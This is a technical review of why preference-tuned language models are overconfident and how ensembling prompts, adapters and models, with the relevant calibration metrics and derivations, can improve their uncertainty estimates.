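# Ensembling prompts, adapters and models to improve language model uncertainty estimates

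## Calibration, preference tuning and ensembles

A large language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and choosing among them. Those probabilities can also be used to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, and application developers use such estimates to decide which answers to pass on and which to check. In the chat models that most people use, the estimates tend to be too high. One remedy is ensembling, which means asking the same question several times while varying the prompt's wording, its examples or the model, and then combining the predictions.

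### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, and 40 of them are right. It gives the other 50 with 60% confidence, and 25 are right. Its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 65%, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

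The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Both bins in the example have a gap of 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, which doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) also reports an "overconfidence gap", which is mean confidence minus accuracy.

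The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) judge each prediction separately. With pᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for both. NLL penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the other metric does. A wrong answer given with 60% confidence has an NLL of 0.92, and one given with 99% confidence has an NLL of 4.6. For a multiple-choice question where the model spreads its probability over all the options, NLL is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct one.

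AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can inflate all its confidences without changing its AUROC, as long as their order stays the same.

The table takes the 100 answers above and changes nothing but the confidence attached to them.

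| Confidence on the two halves | ECE | Brier | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.215 | 0.629 | 0.66 |
| 65% and 65% | 0 | 0.228 | 0.647 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 50% | 0 | 0.205 | 0.597 | 0.66 |

Setting the confidence of every answer to the model's overall accuracy gives a perfect ECE but scores worse on every other measure, because the confidence no longer distinguishes the stronger half from the weaker half. Correcting the calibration without changing the ranking, as in the last row, leaves AUROC the same and improves the other scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. This makes ECE figures from different papers hard to compare directly.

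ECE can also improve while AUROC worsens in real training runs. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 16.4% to 61.7% on a question-answering task. ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38, while AUROC slipped from 0.55 to 0.51. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, those figures imply an average confidence of about 95% before training and nearly 100% after it. ECE fell because the model got more answers right, and its confidence became no more informative.

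### Where a confidence figure comes from

The first source of confidence estimates is token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher takes the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescales them to sum to one. For a longer answer, the usual estimate is the product of the token probabilities, adjusted for length. In a variant called P(True), the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the token "true" as the estimate.

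A second measure of confidence is agreement among sampled answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question, grouped those that meant the same thing ("Paris", "It's Paris") and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. This method is called self-consistency when all the samples come from one model and one prompt.

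Third, a user can ask the model how confident it is, and the model replies "I am 80% sure" or picks a label such as "somewhat high". These three sources may disagree. A model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so researchers have to specify which source a calibration result concerns.

Any commercial interface that returns text allows sampled answers and stated confidence. Some interfaces withhold token probabilities, as Xie, Liu and Yao note in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026). But in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense applied P(True) to OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.2, so its interface evidently returned the probabilities they needed.

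### How tuning sharpens probabilities

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues this next-token training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), this teaches a model how to respond but not which of two responses is better. Developers use preference tuning to teach the latter. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's rankings of answers and then adjust the language model to earn high rewards, usually with the PPO algorithm. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, often with GRPO, a relative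 of PPO.

Next-token training encourages calibration because its loss is NLL. Suppose a model is 70% confident but 60% accurate on a group of questions. Shifting some probability away from its favoured answers on those questions would lower the loss, so a well-trained model should already have made that correction. Nakkiran and colleagues proved more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. It is a plausible assumption that real training finds these corrections. Finding them also requires the model to predict the distribution of its own answers before it begins to write, which it often cannot do when it reasons at length first.

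Optimizing reward does not in itself push a model's probabilities toward calibration. The standard RLHF objective is average reward minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting from the starting model. Its ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales. For example, if two answers start at 60% and 40%, the first has a reward one unit higher, and β is 0.5, then the first ends at 92%. The accuracy of such answers affects this result only through the reward, and training a reward model on rankings does not require it to encode accuracy as a probability.

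Xie and colleagues make a similar argument about the algorithms used in practice. PPO and GRPO raise the probability of any answer that scores above expectation, and repeated updates can turn a slight advantage into near certainty. DPO rewards a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, measured relative to the starting model, but its objective does not tie the resulting probability to a frequency.

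Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe the outcome of preference tuning as "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that reflected their preferences would split its probability 70 to 30, but a tuned model puts nearly all of it on the preferred answer. They argue that the same happens on multiple-choice exam questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

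A bias in reward models can separately inflate the confidence that language models state. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took the "rejected" (worse) response from each pair in RewardBench, a dataset for testing reward models. They attached a high confidence score to one copy and a low score to another, then ran both through a reward model. The high-confidence copy scored higher in 2,598 cases and the low-confidence copy in 374. Training against such a reward model therefore rewards a language model for stating high confidence. Consistent with this, models tuned with PPO or DPO stated higher confidence on a commonsense quiz than their SFT-only versions.

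### How much damage tuning does

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included two calibration plots for part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal that represents perfect calibration, but the post-trained model's did not. Few developers have published such results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine later model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most measurements therefore come from outside researchers working on smaller models whose weights are public.

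Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide the cleanest recent comparison. They ran six models on MMLU in three conditions: the base version, the tuned version given the same plain prompt, and the tuned version inside its chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. They call the tuned versions "instruction-tuned", but these are the developers' finished chat models, so the figures combine the effects of instruction tuning and everything after it. Their ECE covers the probabilities of all four answer options.

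| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning raised ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and the template added another 2.7. The paper reports these increases as percentages, but they are percentage points; in relative terms, ECE more than tripled. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, but the Brier score still worsened from 0.153 to 0.217. Results varied widely between models. Within each family, the larger model was better calibrated after tuning, and Llama 3.1 70B lost little calibration.

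*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured confident errors after each stage of training. It tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at the published stages of Tülu 3, an open training recipe, on 22,267 factual questions, and counted wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence, measured by token probabilities. The base model produced 63, the SFT version 258, the DPO version 621 and the final version, after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, 852. These counts overstate the damage because correct answers at that confidence multiplied too. The share of answers at that confidence that were wrong rose from about 4% in the base model to 8% after SFT, 12% after DPO and 13% in the final version. In a calibrated model the share would be at most 5%, so by this test the base model is acceptable, the SFT version is already overconfident, and DPO increases the error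 share by roughly as much as SFT did. The paper gives conflicting accuracy figures for the other models it compares, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that SFT did less harm to calibration. They used agreement among samples to compare the calibration of three versions of Mistral-7B. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the base and SFT versions were both better. The two results are compatible if supervised training preserves calibration only to the extent that its examples resemble the questions the model is later asked. Xie and colleagues attach the same condition to their own argument.

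Their experiment supports half of that argument. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a finished chat model already trained with reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on seven benchmark tasks.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

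Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the tasks removed most of the miscalibration. GRPO and DPO lowered ECE slightly, although in theory they should raise it. Xie and colleagues attribute this to better accuracy, which does account for most of the change. However, the test started with a model that reinforcement learning had already sharpened, so it is better evidence that SFT can correct miscalibration than that GRPO and DPO cause it.

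Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, gave one instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, different kinds of further training on mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before it began to reason was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.32. But its confidence over a completed solution was the most useful of any version. A vote among only the most confident tenth of its solutions was right 62.8% of the time, against 57.4% for a vote among all of them. The same filter made the SFT version less accurate. These tests measure ranking, not calibration, but they show that reinforcement learning does not spoil every confidence signal.

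### Temperature scaling and ensembles

The standard fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits (the raw scores that it converts into probabilities) by a single constant fitted on labelled data. A constant above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly, while one below 1 concentrates them on the likeliest answers. The model's top answer stays the same in either case.

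Xiao and colleagues tried temperature scaling on three DPO-tuned models, chosen partly for their poor calibration. On questions like those used for fitting, ECE fell from 0.16–0.20 to 0.07–0.11. On a different exam, the gains were smaller for two of the three models, and ECE for OLMo 2 7B fell only from 0.133 to 0.116. Temperature scaling takes little compute and is hard to beat where labelled data match the task, so any ensemble has to improve on it enough to justify the extra compute.

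Modern deep learning adopted ensembles largely through the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017. They trained the same neural network several times from different random starting weights and averaged the predicted probabilities. When the networks favour different answers, the averaged probabilities are less extreme than the individual ones. Their disagreement can also help distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model does not know but could learn, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or chance in the question.

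Training a large language model from scratch several times is too expensive for almost everyone, so ensembles of language models vary something cheaper. The wording of the prompt is the easiest thing to change. If the prompt contains worked examples, ensemble members can use different examples or the same ones in a different order. Someone with access to the weights can train several low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small corrections added to a large model's frozen weights. The members can also be different models, perhaps from different companies.

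Ensembling methods differ in how much access to the model they require. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys uncertainty methods and lists deep ensembles as needing full training and LoRA ensembles as needing fine-tuning. Prompt ensembles need no training, and those that measure agreement between answers to reworded prompts can work from the model's text output alone.

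Sampling one model repeatedly with one prompt takes even less compute, but it misses many of the errors that matter most. Huang and colleagues took the confident mistakes of two tuned models and sampled ten more answers to each question. The same wrong answer came back about 68% of the time for Mistral-7B and 72% for Qwen3-8B. An ensemble can lower confidence in mistakes like these only if changing the wording, examples, adapter or model leads to a different answer.

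## Why averaging lowers confidence and what it leaves uncorrected

An equally weighted average lowers average confidence only where the members favour different answers. Three short derivations show why, and how much error remains however many members the ensemble has. Other pooling methods use different arithmetic.

### Why the top probability falls

Let pₘ(k) be the probability that member m gives to option k. The average over M members is

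p̄(k) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k)

The ensemble's answer is the option with the highest average, k\*. No member gives k\* more probability than it gives its own favourite, so pₘ(k\*) ≤ maxₖ pₘ(k) for every member. Averaging both sides over the members gives

p̄(k\*) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxₖ pₘ(k)

When an ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities, its confidence is at most the mean of their confidences. The two are equal only if every member has the same top choice as the ensemble. Wu and Gales (2021) base their analysis of ensemble calibration on this inequality in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*

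Suppose one member gives option A 90% and option B 10%, while another gives A 30% and B 70%. The members' mean confidence in their preferred options is 80%, but the averaged prediction gives A 60%. If the second member had given A 70% instead, the averaged prediction would give A 80%, the same as the mean confidence. When members agree on the answer and differ only in how sure they are, averaging does not lower confidence below their mean.

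### Why the Brier score improves

Ensemble members may give different answers, so comparing them requires a version of the Brier score that covers every option. This score is the sum of (p − y)² over the options, where p is the probability assigned to an option and y is 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise.

Take one option, and write p̄ for its average probability. Each member's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's own error:

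pₘ − y = (pₘ − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

Squaring this and averaging over the members produces a cross term, 2(p̄ − y) × (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄). The distances from an average sum to zero, so the cross term vanishes. Rearranging what remains gives

(p̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − y)² − (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)²

The Brier score of the average is therefore the members' mean Brier score minus the spread of their predictions around the average. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) traces this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that it also holds for unequal weights. Summing over the answer options extends it to multiple-choice questions.

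For example, two members might give an option probabilities of 90% and 50%. If the option is correct, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. Their average prediction of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower than that mean by 0.04, the spread. If the option is wrong, the members' squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.53. The average prediction has a squared error of 0.49, so the gain from averaging is still 0.04.

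The identity compares the ensemble with its average member, so the best member may still do better than the ensemble. In the example, when the option is correct, the first member's score of 0.01 is better than the ensemble's 0.09. Wood and colleagues show that averaging also never gives a worse NLL than the members' mean NLL, although the size of the gain depends on which answer is correct. For accuracy, however, a majority vote can do worse than its average member.

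A less accurate model can improve an ensemble more than a more accurate one if its forecasts differ more from the others. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts of world events from four off-the-shelf chat models and one model fine-tuned for forecasting. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of the five, but its forecasts differed more from the others. Removing it from the best five-forecast ensemble lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The test had only 113 questions, and the researchers picked the best ensemble on those same questions, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

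### Shared and individual error

A member's error on an option is the probability it gives minus y. Suppose that, across questions, each member's errors have variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of M errors contains M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average error:

(1/M²) × [Mσ² + M(M − 1)rσ²] = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/M)

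*Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) proves the same result for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The table shows the share of a single member's error variance that remains after averaging.

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 70% | 93% |
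| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% | 91% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 60% | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.6, four members remove 30% of the variance, and infinitely many would remove only 40%. By the same formula, M members with correlation r are equivalent to M/(1 + (M − 1)r) independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 when r = 0.6. Real models can be strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a mean error correlation of 0.39 among nine chat models, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

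The floor exists because the members share part of their error. Member m's error on any question can be written as s + uₘ, where s is the same for every member and uₘ is specific to member m. If the individual parts are uncorrelated and have mean zero, averaging M members leaves s unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by M. In the formula above, r is therefore the shared part's fraction of the total variance.

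A constant error doesn't affect the variance, but it also counts as shared error. If every member overstates the chance of "yes" by ten points on every question, so does the average. Overconfidence can be shared or individual. Averaging doesn't reduce it when all members put 95% on the same wrong option, but does when they put 95% on different options, because much of the excess is then individual.

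Whether an error is shared depends on what the ensemble varies. Wood and colleagues separate bias, the error in a model's typical prediction, from the variation around that prediction. If the members come from the same model family and differ only through chance, such as random starting weights, the ensemble keeps their bias in full. If they come from different families whose typical predictions differ, averaging reduces the bias as well. By the same logic, a falsehood that a language model learned in training is a shared error in an ensemble of prompts to that model, but may be an individual error in an ensemble of models from several companies.

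An ensemble whose members disagree more can also perform worse. When Wood and colleagues combined neural networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, small networks disagreed more than larger ones did. The ensemble of larger networks still performed better because its members' individual errors were smaller.

### A worked example with four members

Suppose four ensemble members answer multiple-choice questions with four options. Each member always assigns 95% probability to its chosen option and splits the other 5% evenly among the rest. On 60% of the questions, all four agree, and they are right 80% of the time. On the other 40%, one member dissents, with each member dissenting equally often. On these questions, the majority is right 60% of the time, the dissenter is right 30% of the time, and neither is right 10% of the time.

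On the unanimous questions, the average gives the chosen option 95%, the same as every member. On the split questions, the majority's option gets (3 × 95% + 1.7%)/4 = 71.7%, and the other member's option gets 25%.

| | All four agree | One dissents | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Member confidence | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Member accuracy | 80% | 52.5% | 69% |
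| Member gap (points) | 15 | 42.5 | 26 |
| Ensemble confidence | 95% | 71.7% | 85.7% |
| Ensemble accuracy | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| Ensemble gap (points) | 15 | 11.7 | 13.7 |

Averaging closes about 12 points of the 26-point gap between confidence and accuracy, 9 by lowering confidence and 3 by raising accuracy. All of this improvement comes from the split questions. The unanimous questions make up 60% of all questions and still have a gap of 15 points, so they contribute 9 of the remaining 13.7 points.

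The Brier identity leads to the same conclusion. The members' mean score over all four options is 0.582. Their spread is 0.327 on split questions and zero on unanimous ones, or 0.131 overall. Subtracting this from the mean score gives the ensemble's score of 0.451. Ensembling also makes confidence informative. A single member's confidence is always 95%, so its AUROC is 0.50, while the ensemble's two confidence levels give an AUROC of 0.62.

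### Unanimous wrong answers

In the example, the ensemble gives 95% confidence to a wrong answer on 12% of all questions. If the four members' errors were independent, with each member wrong 31% of the time and equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options, all four would choose the same wrong option on only about 0.03% of questions. Unanimous answers would then be right 99.8% of the time, and 95% confidence in them would be too low. In the example, unanimous answers are right only 80% of the time because the members share mistakes. Adding more members that repeat those mistakes would leave the confidence at 95%.

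Ensemble members can agree strongly on a wrong answer only if many of them make the same error. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that if the leading wrong answer never gets more than half of the wrong votes, any answer with more than half of the total vote must be correct. If all the wrong votes can go to one answer, even near-unanimous agreement does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

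A model's repeated answers to an exam question can all agree and still be wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B, a chat model. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder, expert-level exam, 29% of questions produced unanimous answers, and 79% of those were wrong. Confidence measured by agreement would be 100% in all of these cases. The samples all came from one model, so an ensemble with more varied members might do better.

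Other signals can still separate correct unanimous answers from wrong ones. On MedQA, the probability that Qwen3-8B assigned to the text of its answers did this with an AUROC of 0.68. Wang and colleagues also gave the model retrieved documents that argued against its unanimous answer, then asked the question again. Across three exams, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. Averaging token probabilities keeps some of the information in answer probability, since members can agree on an answer with more or less confidence, but it doesn't correct overconfidence that all members share.

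### Averaging calibrated members

Averaging lowers confidence by an amount that depends on how much the members disagree, not on how overconfident they were. If the members are already calibrated, averaging can make the ensemble underconfident.

If the four members keep the same answers, but each assigns 69% to its chosen option and splits the rest evenly, then every member is calibrated, because each is right 69% of the time. The averaged prediction has 69% confidence on unanimous questions, where it is right 80% of the time, and 54% on split questions, where it is right 60% of the time. Overall, its mean confidence is 63% and its accuracy is 72%, so it is underconfident by 9 points.

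Wu and Gales give a general version of this argument. An ensemble's average confidence cannot be higher than that of its average member. If the members and the ensemble all have average confidence equal to their accuracy, the ensemble therefore cannot be more accurate than its average member. This means that any gain in accuracy from averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident. They observed this underconfidence in the averaged predictions of image classifiers trained on a single task, after calibrating the members with temperature scaling.

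Averaging calibrated forecasts can cause underconfidence even without improving accuracy, because the average ignores the evidence provided by agreement between forecasters. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which two forecasters each give an event either 25% or 75%, with all four combinations equally common. When both say 25% the event never happens, when both say 75% it always happens, and when they differ it happens half the time. Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but when both say 25%, their average is also 25%, although the right forecast would be zero.

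Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measure this effect for yes-or-no predictions. Their score is the actual Brier score minus the Brier score that the predictions would earn if they were calibrated. It is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging lowers this score by exactly twice the members' spread, whatever its starting value. In the two-forecaster case the spread is 0.031, so their score drops from zero to −0.062, even though the Brier score improves from 0.188 to 0.156.

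The same thing happens in trained networks. Rahaman and Thiery tested image classifiers trained on blended pictures, which tends to make them underconfident. For one type of ensemble on a 100-category task, averaging raised ECE from 0.049 to 0.091. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports that ensembles of networks forecasting El Niño had a worse ECE than almost all of their members, because averaging raised accuracy while lowering confidence. These networks were each trained for one task and were not overconfident before averaging. Preference-tuned language models usually are overconfident, so lowering their confidence initially improves their calibration.

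## Averaging over paraphrased prompts

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to ask one model the same question in different words. This helps more when the rewordings keep the question's meaning but still change how the model answers.

### Building the ensemble

A language model usually writes the paraphrases, and often the same model answers them. Researchers should check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, but many only tell the rewriting model to preserve it. The answering model answers each version in a separate run. If its interface returns token probabilities, researchers average each answer's probability across the versions, which is called a linear pool. Otherwise, the confidence is the share of versions that produced the most common answer.

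Suppose four versions of a yes-or-no question give "yes" probabilities of 99%, 97%, 90% and 30%. The average is 79%, and agreement is 75% because three of the four versions favor "yes". If the last version had given 55%, the average would be 85%, but agreement would be 100%. Counting answers discards the information that one version was nearly undecided.

A prompt typically contains a task instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", and an input, such as the review itself. The instruction is the same for every input, so a researcher can write five versions, read them all, and use labelled examples to find out which work best. A paraphrase of an input is useful only for that input, so an application that handles thousands of inputs needs a program to write the paraphrases, and there is no way to measure how reliable each one is.

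### Paraphrased questions and an RLHF-trained model

Hua, Svegliato and colleagues ran the most direct test of question paraphrases on a preference-tuned model in *Calibrating Black Box LLMs with Prompt Variations*. They used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model trained with RLHF, both to write the paraphrases and to answer them. They used separate rewriting templates for different question formats, such as fill-in-the-blank and "all except" questions. They then averaged the answer probabilities and, in one condition, applied temperature scaling to the average.

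The test used 100 multiple-choice questions from each of nine sets. Six were MMLU subjects, and the other three were OpenbookQA (science and common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). ECE here is computed over the probabilities of all the answer options.

| Question set | ECE, original | ECE, paraphrases | ECE, temperature | ECE, both | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrases |
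|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 0.111 | 0.084 | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.235 | 0.206 | 0.174 | 0.122 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| LogiQA | 0.232 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.109 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Biology | 0.087 | 0.085 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Nutrition | 0.117 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| History | 0.112 | 0.077 | 0.079 | 0.054 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Physics | 0.195 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.072 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
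| Law | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Marketing | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| All 900 questions | 0.141 | 0.116 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Over all 900 questions, paraphrasing alone cut ECE by 18%, temperature scaling alone by 36%, and the two together by 72%. The Brier score fell from 0.32 to 0.27 with paraphrasing, 0.22 with temperature scaling and 0.21 with both. Added to temperature scaling, paraphrasing more than halved the remaining ECE but barely improved the probabilities overall, and it lowered accuracy by two points.

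The overall ECE of 0.039 also understates the combination's typical error on a single set. The nine separate figures average 0.057, compared with 0.089 for temperature scaling alone. Pooling the questions can let overconfidence on one set cancel underconfidence on another, but that doesn't help a user who asks only about physics.

Marketing was the only set where paraphrasing raised ECE, from 0.037 to 0.047. The model was already well calibrated there, so lowering its confidence could correct little. However, with 100 questions, the standard error of the accuracy alone is about four points, so the one-point rise in ECE may be due to chance. Hua and colleagues do not report how many paraphrases they used or which questions they fitted the temperature on. If they fitted it on the test questions, both temperature results are somewhat optimistic. This bias would be small for one temperature shared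 by all 900 questions and larger for nine separate temperatures.

### Paraphrased instructions and how to weight them

In *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues presented CAPE, a 2023 method that paraphrases the template around the question or reorders the answer options, and can run all the versions as one batch. They report significant calibration gains for instruction-tuned models. In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues tested which facts language models know and found that averaging over automatically varied prompts also improved calibration.

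CAPE gives every prompt equal weight, so a badly worded instruction counts as much as a good one. Tonolini, Massiah and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, proposed BayesPE, which learns the weights from a small labelled set. Let Lᵢ be the total log-likelihood of instruction i, meaning the sum over the labelled examples of the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer. BayesPE chooses non-negative weights wᵢ that sum to one and maximize

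Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ − Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ

The first term favours instructions that predict the labelled answers well. The second is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are equal. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the weights summing to one, gives the solution directly:

wᵢ = e^(Lᵢ) / Σₖ e^(Lₖ)

With no labelled data, every Lᵢ is zero and BayesPE reduces to an equal average. With unlimited data, the differences between the Lᵢ grow without bound, and the best instruction gets all the weight. The shift can happen quickly. If two instructions have average NLLs of 0.30 and 0.34 per example, the better one has 55% of the weight after five examples, 88% after 50, and practically all of it after 500.

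This objective scores each instruction separately, so it doesn't reward instructions for making different mistakes from one another, even though those differences are why an ensemble outperforms its average member. BayesPE therefore protects an ensemble from poor prompts but doesn't select for complementary ones.

Tonolini and colleagues ran 100 experiments, testing five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 40 billion parameters (from the Falcon, MPT and Mistral families) on ten text classification tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Each experiment used five instructions written by GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 labelled examples to set the weights and 200 test examples, and they repeated it ten times with new draws. Compared with using a single random instruction, weighting the instructions equally reduced ECE by an average of 20%, using only the instruction that was most accurate on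 the labelled examples reduced it by 26%, and BayesPE reduced it by 32%.

On average, choosing one good prompt therefore reduced calibration error more than averaging five unselected ones. The three tasks below, all run on MPT-30b-Instruct with worked examples, show how much this result varies.

| Task | One random instruction | Equal average | Best instruction | BayesPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, ECE | 0.069 | 0.061 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
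| Imdb film reviews, ECE | 0.375 | 0.355 | 0.277 | 0.260 |
| Yahoo question topics, ECE | 0.462 | 0.328 | 0.450 | 0.271 |

On Imdb, selecting the best instruction reduced error much more than averaging all instructions equally. On Yahoo, averaging reduced error a lot, while selection barely reduced it. BayesPE matched or beat both methods on both datasets. The Imdb errors are surprisingly large for a classifier with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.92, so the ranking of the methods is safer to rely on than the size of the errors.

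Learned weights need enough labelled data. On Amazon reviews, BayesPE overfitted with five labelled examples and had a worse NLL than the equal-weight average. With several tens of examples, it matched or beat that average. Anyone with 50 labelled examples could also use them for temperature scaling, which these experiments did not include as a baseline.

### Counting agreement when probabilities are hidden

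Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, designed a method for models that return only text. They asked the model ten paraphrases of each question and used the share of matching answers as the confidence. The model always gave its most likely answer, so all the variation in its answers came from the wording. They compared four kinds of paraphrase: replacing words with synonyms, restructuring the sentence, rewriting it freely, and adding context.

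They tested Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on three sets of science questions. The paper does not specify whether these were base or chat versions, although its prompts use the chat format. Synonyms and expansion gave the best results on average. Synonyms reduced Llama 2 13B's ECE on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, from 0.492 to 0.084. But the baseline assigned 100% confidence to every answer, so almost any method that allowed for uncertainty would have beaten it.

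The paper also compares paraphrasing with the model's own token probabilities for the original question, which is a harder test. For each of the nine combinations of model and question set, it uses the kind of paraphrase with the best Brier score on the same test questions, which favors paraphrasing. Even so, paraphrasing gave a worse Brier score in seven cases and lower accuracy in eight, but it had lower ECE in eight and higher AUROC in all nine. For Mistral-7B on the easier ARC questions, ECE fell from 0.128 to 0.045, but accuracy fell from 86.6% to 75.3% and the Brier score worsened from 0.264 to 0.297. Some of the AUROC gain may come from the new mistakes, because when a few paraphrases spoil a question that is easy in its original wording, low agreement will flag the resulting error.

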